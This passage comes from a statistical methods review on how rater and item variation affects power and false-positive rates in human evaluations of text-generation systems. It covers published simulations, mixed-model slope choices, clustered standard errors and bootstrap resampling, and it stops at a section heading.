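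The formula no longer has a separate rater term, but it still accounts for variation among raters. Each of the 300 differences contains one rater's slope and one pair's residual noise, so both variances are divided by 300. The analyst cannot separate the two and does not need to, because the ordinary standard deviation of the differences includes both. It also includes variation in the item slopes, since each visitor wrote a different prompt.

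With the "high variance" figures, that standard deviation is 0.41. Dividing it by the square root of 300 gives a standard error of 0.024, so the minimum detectable difference is 0.066, the same as the full formula gave for this layout. The researcher doesn't need a mixed-effects model to draw a conclusion about visitors of this kind and the prompts they write.

Collecting one rating per person does not remove the item term if people share items. If the 300 visitors each judged one of ten prompts, with 30 visitors per prompt, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.14 instead of 0.066. An analyst who relied on the independence of the raters would miss this increase, which arises because the 30 differences for each prompt share that prompt's slope.

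The simple analysis can still work if people rate more than once. *The Stimuli-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, a blog post replying to Raaijmakers and colleagues, notes that when each participant gets different items, variation among items becomes part of the variation between participants. If 30 raters each score ten items that nobody else sees, the analyst can average each rater's ten differences between the systems and test the 30 averages. Their spread reflects rater slopes, item slopes and residual noise in the right proportions. This test, F1, is correct even if the systems' relative quality varies greatly between items.

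### Why replications need new items

Researchers who repeat a study recruit new participants but often reuse the original items. In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue that a replication should use new but comparable samples of both participants and items. Otherwise a peculiarity of the original items will reappear in the replication and look like confirmation.

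Their example is the risky shift, the claim that people favour riskier choices after discussing them in a group. Many groups of participants had shown the effect, but almost all of the research used the same set of dilemmas, which later proved to be highly unrepresentative. This was the kind of bias that worried Wike and Church, and recruiting more people could not have revealed it.

The same thing could easily happen in a rating study. Suppose two systems are equally good on average, the item slopes have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the original study uses 20 prompts. By chance, those prompts will typically favour one system by about 0.03. A replication with 1,000 new raters and the same 20 prompts would measure this gap very precisely, and if the analysis left out the item term, the gap would be about seven standard errors from zero.

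Westfall and colleagues add that a replication often needs more items than the original study, because a fixed number of items limits the power a study can reach. With 20 prompts and a true difference of 0.05, power stays at about a third even with unlimited raters. Reaching 80% power takes at least 64 prompts, and more if the number of raters is limited. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 participants who each respond to 40 items, which they describe as considerably more than researchers normally collect.

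Westfall and colleagues also discuss keeping the original items and adding new ones, which makes a failed replication easier to interpret. If the difference reappears on the old items but not on the new ones, it probably depended on the original choice of items. If it appears on neither, the failure may be due to the raters, the instructions or chance in the original study.

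## Simulations of power based on real rating data

The formula for the standard error suits studies in which raters share the work equally and ratings can be treated as measurements on an evenly spaced scale. For other studies, a researcher can estimate power by using a computer to generate many simulated copies of the planned study and counting how many detect the difference. Card and colleagues and, a year later, Howcroft and Rieser simulated rating studies using variances estimated from real ratings.

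### How a simulation estimates power

The procedure that Card and colleagues describe starts from the test that the researcher plans to run, because the test determines what data the computer has to invent. For three raters, 100 items and a true difference of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the "high variance" figures, the steps are:

1. Draw three raters at random. Each rater gets an intercept and a slope from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.11.
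2. Draw 100 items in the same way, with standard deviations of 0.04 for the intercept and 0.14 for the slope.
3. For every rater and item, the difference between the systems is 0.10 plus the rater's slope plus the item's slope. Start from the baseline plus the two intercepts, add half of this difference for B's output or subtract half for A's, and add a new residual with a standard deviation of 0.26 to each score. This produces 600 ratings.
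4. Run the planned test on the 600 ratings and record whether it finds B significantly better.
5. Return to the first step and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Power is the proportion of repeats in which B is significantly better. A significant result in favour of A counts as a failure. Because the researcher chose the true difference, the same output also shows how much the significant results overestimate it.

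Each repeat of the simulation needs new raters. If the program kept the same three, it would measure the power to detect those three people's average preference, which is usually easier to detect than the preference of people in general. Setting all the rater slopes to zero has a similar effect. Card and colleagues warn that a simulation which "treated all workers as identical would fail to capture this variation". Drawing new raters separately for every item can also overstate power, as *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* points out, because real raters carry their preferences from one item to the next.

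Simulated power is an estimate. If the true power is 80%, a simulation with 200 repeats will usually give between 74% and 86%, and one with 100 repeats between 72% and 88%. Card and colleagues used 200 repeats for each combination of settings, and Howcroft and Rieser used 100, so small differences between their power curves could easily be due to chance.

### Where the variances come from

Published papers rarely report how much raters differ, so Card and colleagues estimated it from six datasets they could obtain, some with 20 or more ratings per item. They fitted a mixed-effects model to each and used the results to choose a "low variance" and a "high variance" setting. The table gives the standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range where the fit produced several slopes.

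| Dataset | Raters | Items | Rater slope | Item slope | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 124 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.25 |
| Summarisation | 96 | 99 | 0.11–0.13 | 0–0.18 | 0.26 |
| Replies on Reddit | 123 | 99 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.23 |
| Machine translation | 176 | 1,997 | 0.04–0.13 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.12 |
| Text steered to a topic or style | 15 | 1,358 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.16 |
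| Methods of sampling text | 140 | 1,399 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.16 |
| *Low variance setting* | | | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| *High variance setting* | | | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Card and colleagues describe the high variance setting as typical of most of their datasets. It closely matches the first three datasets, but those all come from one 2019 study in which crowdworkers judged how typical a text seemed. The other three have much smaller residuals, and two of them have rater slopes close to those in the low variance setting. A researcher without their own estimates should therefore try both settings, as Card and colleagues did.

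The rater slopes may also not be quite what the simulation needs. The language modelling data contain two systems, so raters can disagree about only one difference between systems, yet the fit has two rater slopes, each 0.11. The fits for four other datasets also have one slope too many. At the time, lme4 gave this kind of output when an analyst used the double bar with a categorical predictor, because it then estimated how much raters vary on each system instead of on the difference between systems. If that happened here, the standard deviation of the difference depends on the correlation between raters' harshness towards one system and their harshness towards the other. It would be 0.16 if the correlation were 0, 0.11 if it were 0.5, and 0.07 if it were 0.8, so 0.11 is plausible but only a rough estimate.

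### The results, checked against the formula

Card and colleagues simulated studies in which every rater scored every item. They varied the number of raters, the number of items and the true difference.

With high variance, three raters and 100 items gave 80% power only if the difference was about 0.2 or more. With low variance, a study of 100 items needed at least ten ratings per item to reliably detect a difference of 0.05. A difference of 0.05 matters in practice, since it is a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

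The variance formula gives similar answers. The last column shows the power that a researcher would calculate by assuming that all raters are identical.

| Setting | Raters | True difference | Power from the formula | Power assuming identical raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 3 | 0.20 | 83% | over 99% |
| High variance | 10 | 0.10 | 72% | over 99% |
| Low variance | 3 | 0.05 | 39% | 77% |
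| Low variance | 10 | 0.05 | 73% | 92% |

For three raters and high variance, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.19, close to the simulated result of about 0.2. Both figures use the cutoff of 1.96, which is too low for three raters. The agreement is looser for low variance, where ten raters fall slightly short of 80% power and the formula requires about 15.

Even in the low variance setting, rater slopes contribute 61% of the variance of the study's average with three raters, and leaving them out doubles the calculated power to detect a difference of 0.05.

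Card and colleagues conclude that studies should use more raters per item. In their simulations every rater scores every item, so the number of raters per item equals the total number of raters, and the simulations can't show which matters more. Under the formula, the total matters more, as the layouts with 300 rating pairs showed.

### Treating ratings as ordered categories

Howcroft and Rieser corrected two problems in these simulations. First, Card and colleagues generated ratings by adding up normally distributed numbers, so a simulated rating could be 0.437 or even 1.2, whereas a real rater has to choose one of five or six categories. Second, lme4 reports a t-value without a p-value, and Card and colleagues treated the t-value as if it came from a normal distribution, which lme4's developers advise against. Howcroft and Rieser instead used an add-on package that approximates the degrees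 of freedom.

To generate realistic ratings, they used an ordered probit model. It assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of a text's quality, which the model does not observe directly, and that a set of thresholds divides this impression into categories. A six-point scale has five thresholds. The rater chooses category *k* if the impression falls between thresholds *k* − 1 and *k*, which happens with probability:

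$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \eta)$$

Here η is the sum of the system, rater and item effects, the τs are the thresholds, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 replaces the residual.

Suppose the thresholds are −1.2, −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 1.2. A text with η = 0 gets the top rating 12% of the time and averages 3.5 points. Raising η by 0.3, half the distance between thresholds, raises the chance of a top rating to 18% and the average to 3.93. The same increase has a smaller effect on the ratings of a text that is already good. If η rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the average rises by only 0.28 points instead of 0.43. A linear model would treat these as two different advantages and count part of the difference as variation in item slopes, although B is better by 0.3 on η in both cases.

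Howcroft and Rieser fitted this model to six datasets, each with about 4,000 to 41,000 ratings. Card and colleagues had also used four of them, and the other two contained restaurant descriptions that systems had generated from structured data. The number of raters is unknown for the restaurant data, so those ratings are a weak basis for estimating how much raters differ. The low and high variance settings used the smallest and largest variances from the fits, and a "general" setting used the average.

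They then simulated 100 studies for each combination of settings, with 50, 100 or 500 items and three or ten ratings per text. They set the difference between systems to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the distance between adjacent thresholds, to match the differences of 0.05 to 0.20 in the earlier simulations. Each rater scored 25 texts.

The ordinal analysis had more power than the linear one in every comparison, especially when the difference was small or the variance high. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the linear analysis with 100. Nine of the 12 system differences in the real datasets were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings per text, a study needed the ordinal analysis to detect a difference of that size, except in the low variance setting.

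The number of raters changes with the number of items. A study with 100 items, two systems and three ratings per text has 600 ratings, so at 25 ratings per person it needs 24 raters. A study with 50 items needs only 12. Comparing the two therefore shows little about the effect of halving the items while keeping the same raters.

With 24 raters and the high variance setting of Card and colleagues, the formula gives about 99% power to detect a difference of 0.15. Howcroft and Rieser's linear analysis did not reach 80% power for a difference of the same relative size, so their simulated studies presumably contained much more variation. Some of this variation is in the residual. Their thresholds are about 0.6 apart on average, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to 1.6 scale points, or 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 in the high variance setting. Their title describes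 human evaluations as "even more under-powered than you think", but this conclusion depends on their assumption of noisier ratings as well as their choice of analysis.

### Does the ordinal analysis have an unfair advantage?

Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from an ordered probit model and then analysed them with the same kind of model. The ordinal analysis's assumptions therefore matched the data exactly, which is not guaranteed with real ratings.

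In *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data*, Olsson (2022) ran a simpler simulation comparing two groups of 10 or 30 people each, with one rating per person on a five-point scale. The ratings came from an ordered probit model with three degrees of skewness. The probit analysis had the highest power in every case, which Olsson calls "not surprising", since the data were generated to fit it. The ordinary t-test came second, and the Wilcoxon test, which uses only ranks, came last. With 30 people per group, the differences between the three were small.

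Olsson's study has no repeated raters or items, so it cannot rule out a larger advantage for ordinal analysis in a mixed-effects model. But a doubling of efficiency looks surprising, because the ordinal analysis had the same built-in advantage in Olsson's study and gained much less from it.

Howcroft and Rieser also tested significance differently in the two analyses. They corrected the linear analysis for its degrees of freedom, but took the ordinal p-values directly from an R package that uses the normal cutoff of 1.96 for mixed models. With 12 raters, the corrected cutoff can be as high as 2.2. This difference would give the ordinal analysis up to about ten percentage points more power, and more false positives. That is too little to explain the ordinal analysis's whole advantage. But a comparison of power is fair only if both analyses have the same false-positive rate, and the results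 do not show whether they did, because Howcroft and Rieser did not simulate equally good systems.

A much larger simulation found that linear models work well on ordinal data. In *A Simulation Study to Compare Inferential Properties when Modelling Ordinal Outcomes*, Inerle, Pauly and Berger (2026) used four ordinal models to generate 2,000 datasets for each of 4,032 settings, with 250 to 1,000 observations and three, five or seven categories. They measured power and false positives. The linear model and the proportional odds model, a close relative of the ordered probit, gave the most reliable tests. The more flexible ordinal models were often hard to fit, and in 1,150 settings one of them failed on at least 5% of the datasets.

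Inerle and colleagues recommend the proportional odds model anyway, because it fits ordered categories better and is easier to interpret. They left out mixed-effects models, so their results do not cover studies in which the same people rate many items. Read cautiously, the three simulations suggest that an ordinal analysis may add some power, especially when ratings cluster near one end of the scale, but they do not justify halving the number of items. Better instructions may help more. Howcroft and Rieser report that raters agreed more closely about the restaurant descriptions in a second study that provided training and clearer definitions.

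### Estimates from newer systems

The variances in both sets of simulations come from ratings of 2017 to 2020 text generators. Those systems often made obvious mistakes, and some of the comparisons were between machine-written and human-written text. Newer systems are more alike in quality, but this does not necessarily make raters agree about which is better.

The emoji study described earlier, in which three people rated eight systems on 290 sentences, allows a direct comparison. Its systems are mostly from 2024 and 2025. *Two Emojis of Difference* reports a mean square of 20.25 for the raters' disagreement about systems and 0.64 for the residual. The first number contains the residual variance plus 290 times the variance of a rater's personal liking for a system, so that variance is:

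$$\frac{20.25 - 0.64}{290} = 0.068$$

A rater slope is the difference between a rater's liking for one system and for another, so its variance is twice that of the liking for a single system. Its standard deviation is 0.37 points on the five-point scale, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The residual standard deviation is 0.20. Both are between the low and high settings of Card and colleagues, with the rater slope much closer to the high one. The paper acknowledges that an estimate based on three raters is imprecise, and a 95% interval for the slope's standard deviation runs from about 0.07 to 0.15.

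With these values, the minimum detectable difference for three raters and 290 sentences is about 0.3 of the scale, after adjusting for the small number of raters. The best and worst of the eight systems were only 0.085 apart.

A second estimate comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the story they preferred in each pair. A model trained to reason wrote one story in each pair, and a model without that training wrote the other. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared two DeepSeek models.

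Each choice in this study is already a comparison, so a rater intercept describes what a rater slope otherwise would, which is how strongly a person tends to favour one of the systems. In one comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the raters chose GPT-5's story 60% of the time. The fitted variance between raters was 0.49 on the logit scale, which the model uses for probabilities. A rater one standard deviation below the average would therefore choose GPT-5 about 43% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation above it about 75%. The estimated variance between story pairs was zero. Raters varied more than story pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations of system comparison and rating question.

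The paper calculates that one comparison, with 140 choices, could detect a preference 13 percentage points away from an even split. That calculation allows for differences between story pairs but not between raters. The mixed-effects model allows for both, and its 95% interval for the 60% figure runs from 43% to 78%. That width implies a standard error of nearly 9 points and a minimum detectable difference of about 24 points, almost twice the published 13. The paper notes that its GPT-5 preferences are not significant once the analysis includes variation among raters.

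In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three people scored code that language models had written. The estimated variance was 0.0014 between raters and 2.80 for the error term. The only rater term in the statistical model is an intercept, so the small rater variance shows that the three people were about equally harsh on average. The paper takes it as evidence of high consistency, but it doesn't show that they agreed about which language model wrote better code.

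The two estimates that capture preferences show no sign that raters have become more alike, but the differences to be detected may have shrunk. The story study used a rating framework that earlier researchers had tested on stories by humans and weaker systems. In that test, the average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean that another five readers would give the same averages. For stories by GPT-5 and its competitors, the reliability was about 0.27.

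## Simulations of false positives and the choice of analysis

Treating all raters as identical overstates the power of a planned study and makes the final test more likely to show differences between systems that are equally good. In Forster and Dickinson's most extreme simulations, testing across only participants or only items produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. For a test at the 5% level, at least half of all experiments without a true effect would give a significant result.

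A rating study can come close to this without being extreme. With three raters, 100 items and the "high variance" figures of Card and colleagues, the true standard error is 0.068, but a paired test across items ignores the differences between raters and estimates it as about 0.025. If the systems are equally good, the test will still find a significant difference in about 46% of studies, or about 22% in the "low variance" setting.

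Collecting more items makes false positives more common. With 1,000 items, the estimated standard error falls to 0.008 while the true one stays at 0.064, and the false-positive rate rises to about 81%. Adding raters who score everything lowers the rate only slowly, because it also reduces the residual noise and so the estimated standard error. The rate is still about 36% with ten raters and 22% with 30.

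### False positives with three to 300 raters

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured false-positive rates using variation estimated from their own ratings. They ran two rating tasks, one on coherence and one on repetitiveness. They took 100 news articles with five summaries each, four by automatic systems and one reference summary from the dataset. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and in each task three people scored all 25 summaries in each block from 1 to 7. Nobody rated more than one block, so each task had 60 raters and 1,500 ratings.

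The raters often disagreed about individual summaries. For coherence, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But when Steen and Markert repeatedly divided the ratings into two halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Averages over 30 people can be stable even if individual raters often disagree, especially when the systems differ as much as these did, with averages from 3.5 to 5.3.

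Steen and Markert also had people rank the five summaries of each article. For coherence, the correlation between halves was slightly higher with ranking (0.98) than with scoring, but for repetition it was lower (0.91 against 0.95). Most summaries had no repetition at all, so raters who could not declare a tie probably had to order them arbitrarily.

For the simulations, Steen and Markert fitted an ordered logit model to the scores. It works like the ordered probit model described earlier but assumes a slightly different distribution of noise. Raters and articles each had random intercepts and slopes. Steen and Markert then set the differences between systems to zero, kept the fitted variation and generated artificial ratings. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, but the total number of raters ranged from three, who scored everything, to 300, who each scored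 the summaries of one article.

They simulated 2,000 studies per design and analysed them with a t-test and an approximate randomization test. The randomization test repeatedly swaps the systems' labels at random and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the observed one. With three raters, about 40% of the studies gave a significant result at the 5% level, eight times the intended rate. With 60 raters in blocks, the rate was still about 8%. (The variance formula gives about 7% for that layout with the "high variance" figures, which come from other raters and mostly other tasks.) The rate was 5% only when each person judged a single article and the analysis averaged the three ratings of each summary.

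The randomization test failed because it swapped labels as if every judgement were independent, although a rater who prefers one system tends to prefer it on every article. Non-normal ratings can't explain the failure, because the test doesn't require ratings to follow a normal distribution.

Steen and Markert then put the estimated differences between systems back into the model to measure power. They kept 100 articles and three ratings per summary and varied the number of raters from three to 75. Power dropped sharply with few raters, even though the number of ratings stayed the same. They warn that their power figures are probably too high because they treated the observed differences as the true ones, and that the figures are useful only for comparing designs. Their ordinal model also uses the significance cutoff from the normal distribution, which is too low for a handful of raters,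 so power with few raters was probably even lower than the simulations showed.

They also compared crossed and nested layouts with the same number of ratings. In the crossed layout, three raters shared each block of five articles. In the nested layout, each rater had five articles of their own, so the ratings covered three times as many articles. The nested layout always had more power, most clearly in small studies.

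Again using the "high variance" figures, the variance formula gives a standard error 8% smaller for the nested layout than for the crossed one, about the same gain as hiring 18% more raters. The nested layout also provides more independent units, which is an advantage in small studies. Twelve raters form twelve independent units in a nested layout but only four independent blocks in a crossed one.

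### Random intercepts or random slopes

A mixed-effects model can correct the false-positive rate, but only if it includes random slopes. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2012 survey of 20 recent articles in a psycholinguistics journal that used mixed models. Six included only random intercepts, and another six did not describe their random effects.

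Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items. Each participant responded once to each item, with half of the items in each condition, and each item appeared in both conditions across participants. They drew new variances for every experiment, so that slopes ranged from negligible to large. For each number of items, the table shows results from 100,000 experiments without a true effect and 100,000 with one.

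| Analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items | Power, 24 items | Corrected power, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 93.5% | 53.1% |
| Test across participants (F1) | 17.6% | 13.9% | 72.4% | 50.6% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| Min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Mixed model, intercepts and slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% |

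The model with only intercepts did worse than F1, which ignores items altogether. F1 allows for differences in how participants respond to the conditions, whereas the intercepts-only model ignores this variation for both participants and items. Its high power of 93.5% reflects a tendency to find effects whether or not they exist. For the last column, Barr and colleagues lowered the significance threshold of each test with too many false positives until its false positive rate was 5%. The intercepts-only model then had less power than the one with slopes.

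They therefore advise researchers testing a planned hypothesis to fit the "maximal" model, which has every random slope that the design allows them to estimate. For a comparison of two systems in which every rater and every item has scores for both, this is the full lme4 formula given earlier. An intercepts-only model would have a false-positive rate of about 50% with three raters and 100 items.

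### The case against unnecessary slopes

The maximal model becomes very large in experiments with many conditions. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 56 people responded to 32 items under eight conditions. The maximal model has to estimate 36 variances and covariances for the people and another 36 for the items. The software took 39,004 steps to find a solution, which looked reasonable at first. When they examined it more closely, they found that four dimensions accounted for all the estimated variation among people and five for all the variation among items, although the model had assumed eight for each.

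When a model is too complex for the data, the fitting procedure may fail to converge on an answer, or it may converge on an implausible one, such as a correlation of exactly 1. Bates and colleagues recommend removing variances and correlations step by step if the data do not support them. Their final model for this experiment had intercepts for people and items, one item slope, and the correlation between that slope and the item intercept.

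They also doubt that the simulations of Barr and colleagues resemble real experiments. They argue that the simulated effect was unusually large and that the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, were implausibly strong. In the real datasets they reanalysed, simplifying the model never changed a conclusion about the experimental effects.

That last finding also weakens their case, because the extra slopes had done no visible harm to those conclusions. In a mailing-list thread titled *New paper by Bates et al*, Singmann (2015) questioned the paper's conclusion that confirmatory analyses need not aim for a maximal model. Westfall (2015), replying in the same thread, agreed that researchers mostly care about the fixed effects, and asked what harm an overly complex model does to their interpretation if it converges.

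Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argued in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that using the maximal model reduces power. They simulated response times from 50 people who each responded to 20 items in both of two conditions. The true effect was 25 milliseconds, and the residual standard deviation was 300 milliseconds. When the effect did not vary across people or items, the maximal model had 36.4% power and a false-positive rate of 3.0%. The intercepts-only model, which was correct in this case, had 45.5% power and a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

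The stricter test accounts for almost all of the loss of nine percentage points in power. An exact test with a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 5% would have about 38% power here. Barr and colleagues simulated the same worst case and found only a minor loss of power, which shrank as the number of items grew.

Matuschek and colleagues then increased the standard deviation of both slopes from 0 to 120 milliseconds. For each dataset, they started with the maximal model and simplified it until a further step made the fit significantly worse at a lenient 20% level. The selected model had clearly higher power than the maximal one when the standard deviation was below about 40 milliseconds. Its false-positive rate was above 5%, but not much higher than the maximal model's rate at its worst. In a smaller experiment, with 30 people and ten items, the gain in power extended to standard deviations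 of about 90 milliseconds.

They do not defend leaving out slopes by default. If both slopes had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, an intercepts-only model would produce about 12% false positives in the larger experiment. The dispute is about whether researchers should use the data or the design to choose which slopes to keep, and both approaches are still in use. The speech study *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes them as the two predominant philosophies in its field. A blog post, *Should we fit maximal linear mixed models?* (2014), suggests that it would be better to recommend running studies with high power.

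### Choosing slopes in a rating study

Slopes in rating data are larger than those for which model selection helped most. In the simulation by Matuschek and colleagues, a slope of 40 milliseconds is 13% of the residual standard deviation. In the two settings from Card and colleagues, rater slopes are 25% and 42% of the residual standard deviation, and item slopes are 54% and 81%. In most rating studies, dropping a slope can therefore help only a little, and wrongly dropping one could produce many false positives.

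Neither side simulated experiments with fewer than 24 people, and the risk is even greater with three raters. Suppose an analyst with three raters and 100 items keeps the rater slope only if a test finds significant variation among raters. Under the "high variance" setting, a test at the 5% level will miss that variation in about a quarter of studies, because three raters can easily agree by chance. In those studies the false-positive rate is again about 46%, which brings the overall rate to about 12%. With the 20% threshold, the overall rate is about 8%.

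Forster and Dickinson proposed a similar procedure in 1976, in which preliminary tests of the variances decide which main test to use. According to Barr and colleagues, Clark had already rejected such a procedure as unnecessarily risky. Barr and colleagues found that starting from intercepts and testing the slopes in an arbitrary order often left out a slope that belonged in the model. Starting from the maximal model or adding whichever slope improved the fit most was much safer, but neither approach gained much power.

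Including the slope solves only part of the problem. In about one in ten studies with three raters and 100 items, the raters agree so closely by chance that the model estimates their slope variance as zero. The analysis then treats the difference between systems as the same for every rater, even though the formula contains `(system | rater)`. The usual significance cutoff is also too low for three raters, as explained earlier.

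Convergence is rarely a problem with two systems, because the model estimates only three variances and covariances for raters and three for items. With *k* systems, it estimates *k*(*k* + 1)/2 for each. For the five sets of summaries in Steen and Markert's study, that is 15 for raters and 15 for articles. For the eight systems in the emoji study, it would be 36 for raters alone. The experiment that Bates and colleagues reanalysed also required 36, but it had 56 participants, while the emoji study had three raters.

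One solution is to compare two systems at a time. Another is to replace the rater term with `(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system)`, which gives each rater an overall level of harshness and a separate liking for each system. This requires estimating only two variances, however many systems there are, but assumes that raters' liking varies by the same amount for every system. The analyst can simplify the item term in the same way.

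If a model does not converge, Barr and colleagues recommend checking the data first and then removing the correlations between intercepts and slopes. Removing these correlations did not change the false-positive rate in their simulations. They would even remove the intercepts before the slope for the effect of interest, because a missing intercept mainly reduces power, while a missing slope creates false positives.

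Researchers do not always follow such an order. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists removing slopes at random and ignoring the error message among current practices. It also questions whether non-convergence shows that a model is too complex, as Bates and colleagues maintain. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, fixed its order of removal in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever model gives a significant result. But the plan removed all slopes before any intercepts, so in the worst case it would have ended with the kind of model Barr and colleagues warn against.

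### Averaging within independent blocks

A researcher can avoid these choices by designing the study so that a simple test is correct. In Steen and Markert's layout, no two blocks share a rater or an article, so the researcher can average all the differences between two systems within each block and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 block averages. When no two raters share items, the same method works with one average per rater.

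Averaging loses little power with 20 blocks. Under the "high variance" figures, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.086, compared with 0.082 for a mixed model. Steen and Markert likewise found that averaging lost no power when there were enough blocks.

The method works poorly when there are few blocks. Three raters who score everything form a single block, so no test is possible. Twelve raters in four blocks allow a t-test, but with three degrees of freedom the cutoff is 3.18 instead of 1.96. A randomization test on four blocks can never give a significant result, because there are only 16 ways to swap the labels and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. The randomization test needs at least six blocks to give a p-value below 0.05, which means 18 raters if three share each block, or six if every rater has their own items.

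The researcher also has to plan the blocks before collecting ratings. Steen and Markert point out that a crowdsourcing study that lets people rate as much as they like is unlikely to produce independent blocks.

### Two-way clustered standard errors

When raters and items overlap irregularly, a two-way clustered standard error accounts for both without a mixed model. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each rating pair's difference to get a deviation, *u*. If a rater prefers B more than most people do, that rater's deviations tend to be positive, and their total is large. The formula squares the total for each rater and for each item:

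$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar d) = \frac{\sum_r \left(\sum_i u_{ri}\right)^2 + \sum_i \left(\sum_r u_{ri}\right)^2 - \sum_{r,i} u_{ri}^2}{N^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of rating pairs. The last sum is needed because the other two both include the square of each individual deviation, which should be counted only once.

In the example of three raters who disagree, the raters' averages are 0.15 above, equal to and 0.15 below the overall average. Over 100 items, their deviations from the overall average total +15, 0 and −15. In the clustered formula, the squares of these totals add up to 450, which is divided by the square of the number of ratings, 300². This gives a variance of 0.005 and a standard error across raters of 0.07, compared with 0.09 from the correct calculation earlier. The clustered result is too small because the formula divides by the number of raters, while an ordinary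 standard deviation divides by one less.

If disagreement among raters is the only source of error, the clustered formula with a cutoff of 1.96 produces false positives in about 25% of studies with three raters, 10% with ten and 6% with 30. The correction, which multiplies the rater part by *m*/(*m* − 1) and takes the cutoff from the t-distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, brings the rate back to 5% in this simple case. With three raters, however, it also leads to the very large minimum detectable differences calculated earlier.

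### Resampling raters and items

A bootstrap estimates the standard error by drawing new datasets at random from the existing one and measuring how much the average varies between them. The usual version draws individual observations with replacement, so for 300 rating pairs from three people, it divides the rater variance by 300 instead of by 3.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a version of the bootstrap that draws raters and items separately. It draws as many raters as there were in the study, with replacement, and does the same with items. The new dataset contains the ratings that the selected raters gave to the selected items. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains with an example of participants and words, if a person is drawn twice and an item three times, each of that person's observations on that item appears six times.

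McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can exactly reproduce the variance when raters and items are crossed. Owen showed that resampling raters and items separately slightly overestimates the variance in large datasets, mainly because it counts the residual noise three times. For 30 raters who all score the same 100 items, the standard error is only about 5% too large under the "high variance" figures.

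Owen's example was a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which the average was 0.02 stars higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. Even with so many ratings, this difference could have depended on which customers and films were in the data. But it was about eight times its bootstrap standard deviation, so Owen concluded that it was real.

Bootstrapping both raters and items is a poor choice for nested layouts. If 30 raters each score ten items that no one else sees, the standard error is nearly 50% too large, because the bootstrap inflates both the item variation and the residual. With this layout, the researcher should resample only the raters and keep each rater's ratings together.

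Its mathematical justification also requires many raters and many items. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method gives valid inferences as the number of clusters grows, and three raters are far too few for that result to apply. Drawing three times with replacement from three raters has 27 equally likely outcomes. One consists only of the rater most favourable to A, and another only of the rater most favourable to B. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at either end.

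With many items, the bootstrap interval therefore runs from the lowest of the three raters' averages to the highest. It excludes zero whenever all three raters prefer the same system. If the systems are equally good and each rater is equally likely to prefer either one, the interval excludes zero in a quarter of studies.

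## Resampling of large rating datasets: more raters or more items

A few datasets contain so many ratings that a researcher can test a study design by drawing smaller studies from them. In DICES, for example, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. To test a study with ten raters and 50 conversations, the researcher picks that many of each at random and analyses the resulting 500 ratings as if they were the whole study. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the result depends on which raters and conversations are picked.

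Resampling needs fewer assumptions than the simulations described so far. It doesn't assume that raters' preferences follow a normal distribution, because the ratings come from real people, including those who use the scale oddly. But it treats the dataset as if it were the whole population. A researcher who draws 300 raters from a pool of 123 will draw many of them more than once, and the repeats add no new opinions. Small resampled studies that each use most of the dataset also share most of their ratings, so their results agree more than those of separate studies would.

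Researchers who work with large rating datasets disagree about how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology generally recommends more ratings per item, while another team at Google recommends one rating per item and as many items as possible.

### Models compared with human labels

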